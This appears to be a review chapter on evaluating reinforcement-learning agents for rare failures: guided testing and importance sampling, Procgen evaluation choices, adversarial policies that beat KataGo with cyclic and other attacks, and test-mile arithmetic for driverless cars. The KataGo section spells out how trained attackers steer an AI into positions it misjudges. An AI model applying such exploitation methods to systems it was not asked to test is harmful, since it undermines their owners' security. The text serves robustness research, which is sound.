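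Even a detector that looks at the right features can give mostly false alarms when dangerous states are rare. Suppose 1 state in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches every dangerous state but also flags 1% of safe ones. In a million states, it would flag all 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones, or about a hundred false alarms for each real one. A supervisor who finds nothing wrong 99 times out of 100 may well stop looking carefully. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 to produce one false alarm for each real one.

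Published results can make such a detector look better than it would be in use. Kenton and colleagues judged their danger scores in the standard way, by plotting the share of deaths predicted against the share of safe cases that raised a false alarm. Neither share depends on how common deaths are, so a detector with the same curve can be useful where deaths are common and useless where they are rare. The mentor experiments don't test for this problem either, because every test level came from the altered game. A fair test for deployment would mix a few altered levels into many thousands of ordinary ones and count the calls to the mentor.

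### What a Procgen gap measures

Keshari (2026), an independent researcher, argues in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that a generalization gap means little unless readers also know what random play would score on the same levels. He trained agents on eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, then tested each agent both by sampling actions from the policy's probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. The table shows average scores on new levels for four of the games.

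| Game | Random play | Actions drawn by the policy's probabilities | Always the most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same network scores five times as much as random play under one rule and about half as much under the other. An agent that always takes its most probable action may repeat a failing move forever, whereas some randomness would eventually make it try another, though Keshari did not establish that this was the cause. He examined the published code of twelve earlier projects, eleven of which tested agents on new levels. All eleven sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, nine of them without an explicit setting in the evaluation code. He does not claim that any published result is wrong, but a developer who tests an agent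 under one rule and deploys it under the other has in effect tested a different policy.

CoinRun gives 10 points for reaching the coin, so a score of 5.72 means that the agents reached it on about 57% of new levels. Their generalisation gap was only 0.02 points because they did about equally badly on the training levels. The gap was much larger in Heist, a maze game in which the player must find keys to open locks. After 25 million steps, agents scored 6.94 on training levels, well above random play, but 3.00 on new levels, which was indistinguishable from random play. The gap therefore reflects what the agents had learned about the training levels, and a method that reduced it by making them worse at those levels would wrongly appear to be an improvement.

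Keshari acknowledges that most of these agents were undertrained by the usual standards, and the action rule may have less effect in agents with more settled policies. Random play is also an easy comparison to beat. Cobbe and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent that could not see the screen, and it scored 5 out of 10, only slightly below Keshari's agents. Keshari's case for reporting a baseline, which takes minutes to measure, holds despite these limitations.

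Researchers have also tried to use more than an agent's score to predict how well it will generalise. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on the parameters of 3,000 CoinRun agents, each trained on 20 levels and tested on 500 new ones. However, it predicts average reward, which does not distinguish a death from a timeout.

Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, look at individual states instead of counting successes, which they say takes many test environments and does not reveal which actions caused a failure. They use a *certificate*, a function that gives each state a number for how far the agent still has to go. A neural network learns this function from demonstrations of successful and failed runs. The number should be zero or higher in safe states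 and negative in unsafe ones, and it should fall at every step until the agent reaches the goal. It should also fall from one task in a series to the next. They then run an agent on unseen tasks and measure the percentage of states that violate these conditions.

The method was tested on a simulated car and two simulated robot arms. Agents trained on four or five tasks and were then tested on 6 to 15 new ones. Agents with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. Obstacles made generalisation much harder, and some runs had violation rates above 90%.

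Part of this correlation comes from how the researchers count violations. Once an agent hits an obstacle, every remaining step is a violation, so an early crash produces a high rate. The comparison is more informative for tasks without obstacles, where the same pattern held. The mathematical guarantee also covers only the demonstrations, not the agent under test. The method needs a planner that can already solve the training tasks. In the car experiments, each new task only moved the start, the goal or both by a fixed distance. A certificate can identify the step at which an agent went wrong in such a series, but its value comes from another neural network, which may be unreliable in states unlike any in the demonstrations.

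## Simulated driving and humanoid agents that seldom fail

The CoinRun agents failed on levels they had never seen, often enough for a test of a thousand levels to show it. An agent can also fail in situations that its training does produce, but so rarely that an ordinary test may miss the failures. Uesato and colleagues studied two such agents in simulation and developed a way to find their failures and estimate how often they happen.

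One agent drove a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. Each episode used a new track, generated from 12 numbers that described its bends, and any collision with a wall counted as a catastrophic failure. The other agent had to keep a jointed humanoid body standing. Each episode began in one of about 60 million poses, and a fall counted as a catastrophic failure. The poses came from recordings of another trained agent. The researchers discarded every recording that ended in a fall, so it was possible to stay up from every pose they kept.

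Neither agent's failures can be explained by a test that was harder than its training. The humanoid's test poses came from the same distribution as its training poses. The driving agent had trained on sharper bends than the test tracks contained, and training on those bends cut its failure rate about twentyfold.

### What a test as long as training can miss

Uesato and colleagues trained five humanoid agents for a little under 300,000 episodes each. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The probability that a random test of 300,000 episodes would show no falls at all is

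(1 − 1/110,000)^300,000 ≈ e^(−2.73) ≈ 0.065

A test as long as training would thus miss every failure about 6.5% of the time. Developers usually test for much less time than they train, and a test of 30,000 episodes would show no falls about 76% of the time. The most reliable of the five agents fell once in 180,000 episodes, so even a test as long as training would show no falls from it about 19% of the time.

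Random testing is also poor at comparing agents. Uesato and colleagues saved 50 versions of a humanoid agent at regular points in its training and tried to pick the most reliable. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so the results could not distinguish between those 36. Picking the latest version would not have worked either, because reliability fluctuated during training. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of falls, which leaves training with little information about how to prevent them. To measure the differences between versions, they had to run each one for 160,000 episodes, which took 231 processor-days in total, and two versions still had not fallen.

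Testing the average return can be harder still. If an episode's loss lies between 0 and a, a standard guarantee called Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured average loss is unlikely to understate the true one by more than ε if the number of episodes is at least

n = a² ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

Here δ is the accepted chance of error. Because n grows with the square of a, a crash with 100 million times the loss of an ordinary bad episode raises the required n by a factor of 10¹⁶. This is a worst-case guarantee. Testers who know the loss from a crash can do much better by estimating the crash rate and multiplying it by that loss, though they still need to observe some crashes.

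### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A tester who knew which starting conditions were dangerous could focus on them. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a *failure predictor*, a network f that estimates the probability of failure from a starting condition x. Runs of the finished agent would be poor training data, because 300,000 runs of the median humanoid would contain only about three falls. Earlier versions of the agent fell far more often, and the researchers could record those falls during training without any extra runs.

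For each training episode, the researchers recorded the starting condition, the stage of training, the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, and whether the agent failed. They excluded the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often. They then trained a predictor to estimate the chance of failure from the first three. To search for failures in the finished agent, a program drew 1,000 random tracks for the driving agent or 10,000 random poses for the humanoid, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new draws until the agent failed. Scoring the candidates took little time compared with running the simulator.

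A simplified case shows why data from weak versions can help. Suppose the probability of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g is the difficulty of the starting condition and h is the weakness of version θ of the agent. A version that fails 100 times as often as the finished agent provides 100 times as many failures from which to learn g. These failures reveal little about h for the finished agent, but the search only needs to rank starting conditions, and an error in h doesn't affect the ranking because it changes every score by the same factor.

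In driving, random testing took a median of 1,000 episodes to find a first failure, and guided testing took 5. For the humanoid, the medians were 110,000 for random testing and 33 for guided testing. Even counting the time spent training the predictor, guided testing was 27 times faster in driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. With ten times as many candidates in each draw, its medians fell to 3 episodes in driving and 11 for the humanoid.

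### From failures to a failure rate

Failures on hand-picked tracks do not directly show how often an agent fails in ordinary use. Suppose 1% of tracks are hard, and the agent fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Its true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. In 10,000 random runs, about 100 will be on hard tracks and about 10 will fail. A tester who can recognise hard tracks would get about 10 failures from only 100 runs.

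The raw failure rate in the second test is 10%, which is a hundred times too high because hard tracks are a hundred times as common in the test as in use. Each failure should therefore count as one hundredth of a failure, which gives 10 × 0.01 ÷ 100 = 0.001, the true rate. This is importance sampling, which Frank and colleagues had used to evaluate policies in networks with rare link failures. The general formula is

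p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] cᵢ

Here p̂ is the estimated failure probability, n is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i ended in failure and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability of starting condition x in ordinary use, and Q(x) is its probability in the test. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the *importance weight*. Over many repetitions, the average of the estimates approaches the true failure probability, as long as Q gives some probability to every starting condition from which the agent can fail.

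The choice of Q determines how widely the estimates scatter. If f(x) is the true probability of failure from x, the scatter grows with the sum

Σₓ P(x)² f(x) / Q(x)

At the best Q, moving a little of the testing from one starting condition to another cannot reduce the sum. P(x)² f(x) / Q(x)² must therefore be equal for all x, which makes Q(x) proportional to P(x)√f(x). Relative to P, this Q favours dangerous starting conditions, weighting each by the square root of its failure probability.

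Sampling in proportion to f itself, rather than its square root, would concentrate the test too much. Suppose two kinds of track are equally common, and the agent fails once in 100 runs on one and once in 10,000 on the other. The first kind would then get 100 times as many runs as the second. Failures on the second kind would be rare, but each would have a weight of about 50, so the estimate would jump whenever one occurred. If every starting condition has some chance of failure, sampling this way gives the estimate exactly the same variance as random testing, so finding the dangerous tracks adds no precision. With the square root, the first kind gets 10 times as many runs, and the test reaches a given precision with about 40% fewer runs than random testing.

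Uesato and colleagues drew random starting conditions and kept each one with a probability that depended on its predicted risk. They counted how many runs it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. In driving, guided testing needed 750 runs and random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 and 510,000. These gains are much smaller than the gains in finding a first failure, because a search needs to find only one weak spot, while an estimate of the failure rate has to account for all of them. Guided testing also helped in choosing among the 50 saved versions. The version it picked was more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked.

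As with Frank and colleagues' link failures, the estimate will be wrong if the tester misjudges how common dangerous conditions are in real use. Accelerated tests of road vehicles also make dangerous encounters more frequent than they are on real roads, so they have the same weakness.

### Do strong agents fail in the same ways as weak ones?

The predictor is useful only if the finished agent's failures resemble those of earlier versions, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried a simpler method, replaying the exact starting poses that had caused falls in training, the most recent first. This found a failure after a median of 10,000 episodes. However, one of the five humanoid agents survived every old pose but still fell from others, so training had fixed those particular cases without removing the weakness.

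In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tried the method on three other agents: one parked a car, one walked as a humanoid and one drove around a track. Each agent had succeeded in all of its last 100 training episodes. They trained a classifier on each agent's training failures and used it to choose 100 starting conditions from large random samples. The finished parking agent failed in about 13 of these conditions, the humanoid in about 1 and the driving agent in about 5, compared with about 1 each in random testing.

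On training records it had not seen, the humanoid classifier caught 48% of failures, compared with 17% for the parking classifier and 12% for the driving one. Yet when tested on the finished agent, it found no more failures than random testing, to the nearest whole number. A classifier that predicts the failures of an agent in training evidently may not predict those of the finished agent. Part of the difference from the DeepMind results may come from how Biagiola and Tonella counted failures. In the humanoid and driving tasks, they counted a starting condition only if the agent failed in more than half of ten runs, which excluded conditions that cause only an occasional failure. Their agents had also trained for only about 7,000 to 11,000 episodes, which left the classifiers 200 to 270 recorded failures to learn from.

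Three years later, *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption directly on agents that did the same three kinds of task. It reran the finished agents from starting conditions in their training logs. In parking, 71 old failures became passes and 20 old passes became failures. The same counts were 439 and 406 for the humanoid, and 227 and 291 in driving. The approximate percentages below are calculated from these counts and the overall failure rates.

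| Agent | Old failures that still fail | Old passes that now fail | Finished agent's failures that were once passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% | 57% |
| Driving | 62% | 6% | 44% |

Failures in earlier versions of an agent therefore help predict where the finished agent will fail. The finished humanoid and driving agents were about ten times as likely to fail in conditions where an earlier version had failed as in those where one had passed, and the parking agent was nearly 90 times as likely. But more than half of the finished humanoid's failures came from poses that an earlier version had survived. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because Xu and colleagues ran each condition only once, and an agent that falls from a given pose half the time will often fall in one run and not in another. A predictor can also recognise a dangerous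 pose that the agent happened to survive in training if the agent failed from similar poses.

These agents still failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of episodes. The assumption is harder to check for an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes, because collecting enough failures for a comparable test would take an enormous number of runs. It may also be less likely to hold, because training has presumably removed most of the weaknesses that show up in such an agent's training log, and the remaining ones may be of a different kind.

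### Better predictors

Near misses can guide the search for failures when failures are scarce. Biagiola and Tonella trained a second set of agents in simpler environments, where replaying old failures produced only one or two failures per 100 tests. They then trained a predictor on how close each episode had come to failure, measured in driving, for example, by how far the car had strayed from the centre of the road. A search guided by this predictor found about 3 failures per 100 tests in parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 in driving.

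DreamTest uses even more of the training log. Earlier predictors mapped the starting condition directly to pass or fail. Xu and colleagues instead train a *world model*, a network that predicts step by step what the agent will observe and do, and how the environment will respond. From a proposed starting condition, the model generates several imagined episodes and scores the chance that they end in failure. The simulator then runs only the starting conditions with the highest predicted chance of failure.

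Out of 50 such runs, the best version of this method found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the humanoid difference could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and driving, and at most four for the humanoid. The imagined episodes helped most in driving, where the outcome depends on a long interaction between the car and the road. They made almost no difference for the humanoid, probably because its starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

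Xu and colleagues counted only failures that were not already in the training log, which earlier studies had not done. This matters because some search methods start from known failures and modify them. In driving, one such search produced about 37 failures in 50 runs, but 33 were exact copies of failures in the log. A high count can therefore come from repeatedly finding the same weakness. The count also does not give a failure rate, because the method runs the agent on the worst candidates and does not reweight the results.

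### When the test never reaches a failure

An importance-sampling estimate can be badly wrong if the predictor fails to flag a kind of failure. Suppose that, besides the hard tracks in the earlier example, there is another kind of track, making up one in 1,000, on which the agent always crashes but which the predictor rates as safe. The true failure rate is then 0.002 instead of 0.001. A test confined to the hard tracks will still give an estimate of 0.001, and more runs will only make that wrong estimate look more certain.

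A neural network rarely predicts a risk of exactly zero, so the test can usually still include the overlooked tracks. But if they are improbable enough, a test of practical length will probably not include one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, calls this *under-coverage*. Most tests then underestimate the risk, while the occasional test that includes such a failure gives it an enormous weight and overestimates the risk.

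Several recent methods limit the weights with a *defensive mixture*, in which a fixed share ε of the test runs are ordinary random runs, so that no weight can exceed 1/ε. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses one to certify an upper limit on the failure probability over a set of starting states, and *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses one to test language models with very low error rates.

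Overlooked failures are still hard to find with the mixture. With a random share of 10%, the overlooked tracks in the example come up once in 10,000 runs, with a weight of 10. A test of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of missing them and giving an estimate of about 0.001, half the true rate. Otherwise, it will typically include one, which adds 10 ÷ 1,000 = 0.01 and brings the estimate to about 0.011, more than five times the true rate. The average over many tests is correct. For failures that the predictor misses, a test is no more informative than its random runs alone, so the rule of three applies only to those runs.

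Uesato and colleagues had good evidence that their predictor missed few failures. They measured the true failure rates with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes, and the guided estimates agreed with them. They also expected good coverage because a predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates risk, and because they designed their humanoid predictor to raise its estimate for poses unlike any in the log. They suggest also running a random test alongside the guided one and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the number of episodes. But for an agent much more reliable than theirs, checking the guided estimate would take an impractical number of episodes, 20 million or more, and the random test would probably find no failures.

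### Dangers that arise during an episode

Uesato and colleagues controlled only the starting conditions. If a robot is equally likely to fall from every starting pose, for instance because random pushes cause the falls, √f(x) is the same everywhere and random sampling works best. To find such failures efficiently, the tester must also control what happens during the episode.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated four-legged robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes. A network scores possible terrain by the risk that the robot will fail on it. The program chooses risky terrain more often but gives every option some chance of selection. Each choice has its own importance weight, and an episode's weight is the product of these weights. The products can become so extreme that a few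 episodes dominate the estimate. For example, one hundred choices with a weight of 1.1 each give an episode a weight of about 13,800.

He and colleagues also used the risky episodes to train the robot. Six rounds reduced failures to about 2.4 in 10,000, whereas training on randomly chosen terrain produced almost no improvement. The two procedures also differed in training settings and amount of data, so the choice of terrain may not explain the whole difference. The researchers reweighted the training data to restore the normal frequency of each kind of terrain, but note that reweighting cannot recover situations the program never selected.

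On a physical robot arm that picked up a banana, the same approach reduced the estimated failure rate from 11.15% to 3.72%. The estimates are based on 50 trials, but the trials were weighted so unequally that they provided only about as much information as 12 equally weighted trials.

Unlike real machines, a simulated car can crash thousands of times without harm. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. They study an alternative that extrapolates from the worst scores in an ordinary test and needs no actual failures, but it too can underestimate the risk when the test lacks a rare kind of situation that occurs in use.

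## Superhuman Go programs beaten by positions they almost never meet

The simulated cars and humanoids that Uesato and colleagues tested met their dangerous states by chance. But in a two-player game, the opponent's moves help determine which states come up, so an opponent can steer an agent towards states it handles badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

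In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

### Why self-play leaves positions unvisited

KataGo learns by *self-play*, which means that it plays both sides of its training games. Its creator, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports that it learns from no other source. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible next move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the value). KataGo then looks ahead with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which examines one new position at a time. Each such step is a *visit*. At a position x, the search follows the move c with the highest value of

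V(c) + α π(c) √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

Here V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move c, for the player whose turn it is, and π(c) is the policy's probability for the move. N counts the positions examined from a given point onwards, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far. The second favours moves the search has hardly examined, in proportion to the probability the policy gives them. KataGo generally plays the move the search examined most. Training adjusts the policy to imitate the result of the search, and the value to predict the winner.

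By mid-2022 KataGo had trained on about 57 million games, but Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. Apart from some deliberate randomness, a position comes up in those games only if the network and the search rated the moves leading to it highly, so positions that arise only after one side plays a string of poor moves hardly ever appear.

Self-play can reinforce an error. If the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, the opponent, which uses the same network, has no reason to attack it. The group survives, and the game's result appears to support the rating. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, likewise suspect that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration.

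KataGo's training partly addresses this, since about 14% of its self-play games start from specially chosen positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. One example is the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening that earlier programs misplayed. Tseng and colleagues trained their own Go program without these positions, and according to their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the old weakness apparently came back in a game against the professional Ryan Li. But developers can only add positions to correct weaknesses they already know about.

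### Training an opponent to find the errors

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the attacker, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. This required the ability to run KataGo's network on any position, but not access to the network's parameters. The attacker started with random play, so the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

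The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's much larger area, and under the scoring rules those stones kept the area from counting for KataGo. Human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting. But KataGo had trained on these rules and was set to play by them, so a misunderstanding about scoring does not explain the losses.

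KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 of these games. After its last move in each game, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%. The attacker's network, with about a fiftieth as many parameters, predicted that the attacker would win 98.6% of the time, close to the actual rate of 98.8%, so a small network could learn to judge these positions correctly. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network had not learned this because the games looked so unlike its self-play.

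The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that prevented early passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it learned to exploit a different weakness with the *cyclic attack*. The attacker places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group first, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

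The cyclic attacker also beat KataGo without the added rule. It used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human from about 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion. A possible reason, based on the search formula, is that the search relies on the network's policy and value estimates. If the policy gives the saving move a low probability and the value estimate rates the doomed position as won, the search will spend few visits on the saving move.

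Training the attacker took about 2,200 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, at most 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later revised the share to 10%. The attacker beats KataGo only because it has learned KataGo's weaknesses. It is otherwise a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, and it ranked at roughly novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

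People can use the method without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the attacker's game records. He then won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo that was the strongest program available on the KGS server at the time. He also won when the program started with nine extra stones, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since beaten several more leading programs with cyclic attacks.

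### How a negligible probability becomes a near certainty

KataGo's network stayed the same in all of these games, and only the opponent changed. Suppose a program always loses from a certain kind of position, which ordinary opponents reach once in a million games. It then loses one game in a million for this reason, and 57 million training games would contain only about 57 examples. Against an opponent who brings about such a position in 97% of games, the same program loses 97% of the time, 970,000 times as often.

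More generally, the program's loss rate against an opponent o is

L(o) = Σₖ P(k | o) ℓ(k)

where P(k | o) is the probability that a game against o leads to a position of kind k, and ℓ(k) is the probability that the program loses from there. Testing against ordinary opponents measures L for those opponents. An attacker looks for the opponent that makes L as large as possible, so what matters is whether it can reach a bad position, however rarely anyone has done so before. More games against ordinary opponents make the first measurement more precise but do not limit the second. Importance sampling does not solve the problem either, because it reweights results to match a known distribution, and here the attacker chooses the distribution.

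Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. Those years of use were good evidence of how KataGo performs against people trying to play well, but not against someone looking for a flaw.

Game theorists measure this kind of risk by *exploitability*, the gap between the best possible attacker's win rate and the win rate that perfect play guarantees. If each player takes each colour equally often, perfect play guarantees a 50% win rate. If an attacker wins 97% of its games against a program, the program's exploitability is therefore at least 47 percentage points, and a better attacker may exist. For the same reason, a failed attack does not establish that a program is safe.

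An attacker still needs the program's own moves to lead to the bad position. On boards smaller than 12 by 12, Wang and colleagues' attacker never set up the ring, so it won no games by this method.

### Three defences and the attacks that got through

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-built positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo without search beat the original attacker in 94% of games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against this version at 4,096 visits.

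Tseng and colleagues then attacked the December 2023 version of KataGo. A new cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another attacker used a different trick, which FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of this work, describes in *Beyond the Board* (2024). The attacker arranges its stones so that KataGo needlessly sacrifices two of its own. After the attacker captures them, KataGo needs to recapture at once but can't, because that would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules of Go forbid. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule.

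The developer added positions from both attacks to the training data. The cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the "gift" attacker's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic attacker for another 293 processor-days, and it won 75% of games against the May 2024 version.

Their second defence repeated this contest automatically. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo on a mix of games, 18% against the latest attacker and the rest self-play, and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. But the attacker from the ninth round, which KataGo had not trained against, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. An attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the training gave some protection. It also weakened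 KataGo's play somewhat, since the original version won 66% of its games against the retrained one.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, one that might fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but a cyclic attacker beat it in 78% of games. The original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. These results make it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause, although Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the error.

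The table gives the main results. The last column includes the training of any earlier attackers from which the attacker was built.

| Program under attack | Kind of attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training cost as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
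| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training, last attacker | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training, separate attacker | Cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

For the attack on the vision transformer, the attacker trained for an additional 409 processor-days, about 73% of the 563 used to train the program. That share is much larger than in the other attacks, partly because the program had relatively little training.

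### One flaw or an endless supply?

In a forum discussion titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter asks whether KataGo has one or two faults that more training could remove, or whether there will always be a new attack. The evidence so far only partly fits either answer. Most of the reliable attacks are versions of the cyclic attack, and a person who can defend against one version can almost certainly defend against them all, but KataGo learned to resist each version without learning to resist the next. The passing and gift attacks exploit separate faults.

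Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap. The obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as the defence in their nine rounds. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs less computing. It searches for situations an agent handles badly and doesn't train an attacker.

The same pattern has turned up outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a reinforcement learning agent to attack a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Training the network on these attacks cut the agent's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but a retrained agent then found a new weak point elsewhere in the network's input.

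Another approach is to change self-play itself. *GARIP* (2026) keeps the learning policy close to a running average, so that it does not merely adapt to its latest opponent. In the Coin Game, a small two-player test game, a newly trained attacker scored −11.29 against this policy, compared with 7.83 against one tied to a fixed reference. R-NaD, an earlier method with a moving reference, did about as well. But in one of the board games tested, played on a three-by-four board, the constraint only made the program play worse. These games are far smaller than full-size Go, so it is unclear whether the approach would remove KataGo's errors.

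### Does the result apply beyond Go?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their attacker also had advantages that few attackers of a commercial system would have. It could run KataGo's network at will and play about a million games against a copy that never learned from its losses. A program that kept learning during use might fix a weakness before an attacker could fully exploit it.

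Access to the target program helped the attacker, but someone can also find a weakness in an open program and try it on a closed one. The attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two strong programs it had never trained against, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. Pelrine needed only game records to learn the method, and players have used it against FineArt, whose code is not public.

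A more serious limit is that Go is artificial, since the opponent wants the program to lose and chooses half the moves. Where nobody is trying to cause a failure, the failure rate depends on how often dangerous states arise, so it can't be estimated from a 97% loss rate against an attacker.

KataGo made an error that amateurs almost always avoid, even though its average play is far above any human's. Its strength against ordinary opponents did not reveal this weakness. Go should otherwise have been an easy case for making a program robust. The attacker can only place a stone or pass, and since one player's gain is the other's loss, making a program harder to exploit need not conflict with making it play well.

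More training did not remove the error either. As the vision transformer program improved, it lost more often to the original cyclic attacker, and so did a convolutional program that Tseng and colleagues trained for comparison. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a related result from a card game, where agents that were similarly strong when they played each other differed by 28 points when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. However, the experiment trained only one such opponent per defence.

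## Test miles for driverless cars: how much driving shows that rare failures are rare

Unlike in Go, no opponent on the road is trying to make the car fail, so the obvious way to measure its failure rate is to drive it and count the failures. Driverless cars combine trained networks with detailed maps and separate safety checks, so they are not pure reinforcement learning agents. But the arithmetic of counting rare failures is the same for human and machine drivers.

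### Where the figure of 275 million miles comes from

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how many test miles it would take to show that driverless cars are at least as safe as human drivers. Their benchmark was the US road death rate in 2013, when 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

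They treat every mile as an independent trial with the same small probability F of a death. The rule of three, with miles in place of episodes, then gives the distance n that the cars must cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than F:

n ≈ 3/F = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

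Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers has only about a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If one person dies during the test, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

Showing an improvement takes far longer. Suppose the fleet's death rate is lower than the human rate H by a fraction A. The formula that Kalra and Paddock use then simplifies to

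n ≈ 6.2 (1 − A) / (A² H)

The constant 6.2 corresponds to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For a 20% improvement, n is about 11 billion miles, but for a 5% improvement it is 215 billion, because A is squared. The table gives the miles required for deaths and for two more common kinds of failure, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets.

| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
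|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish a low death rate before the cars went on sale.

### What the miles now on record can support

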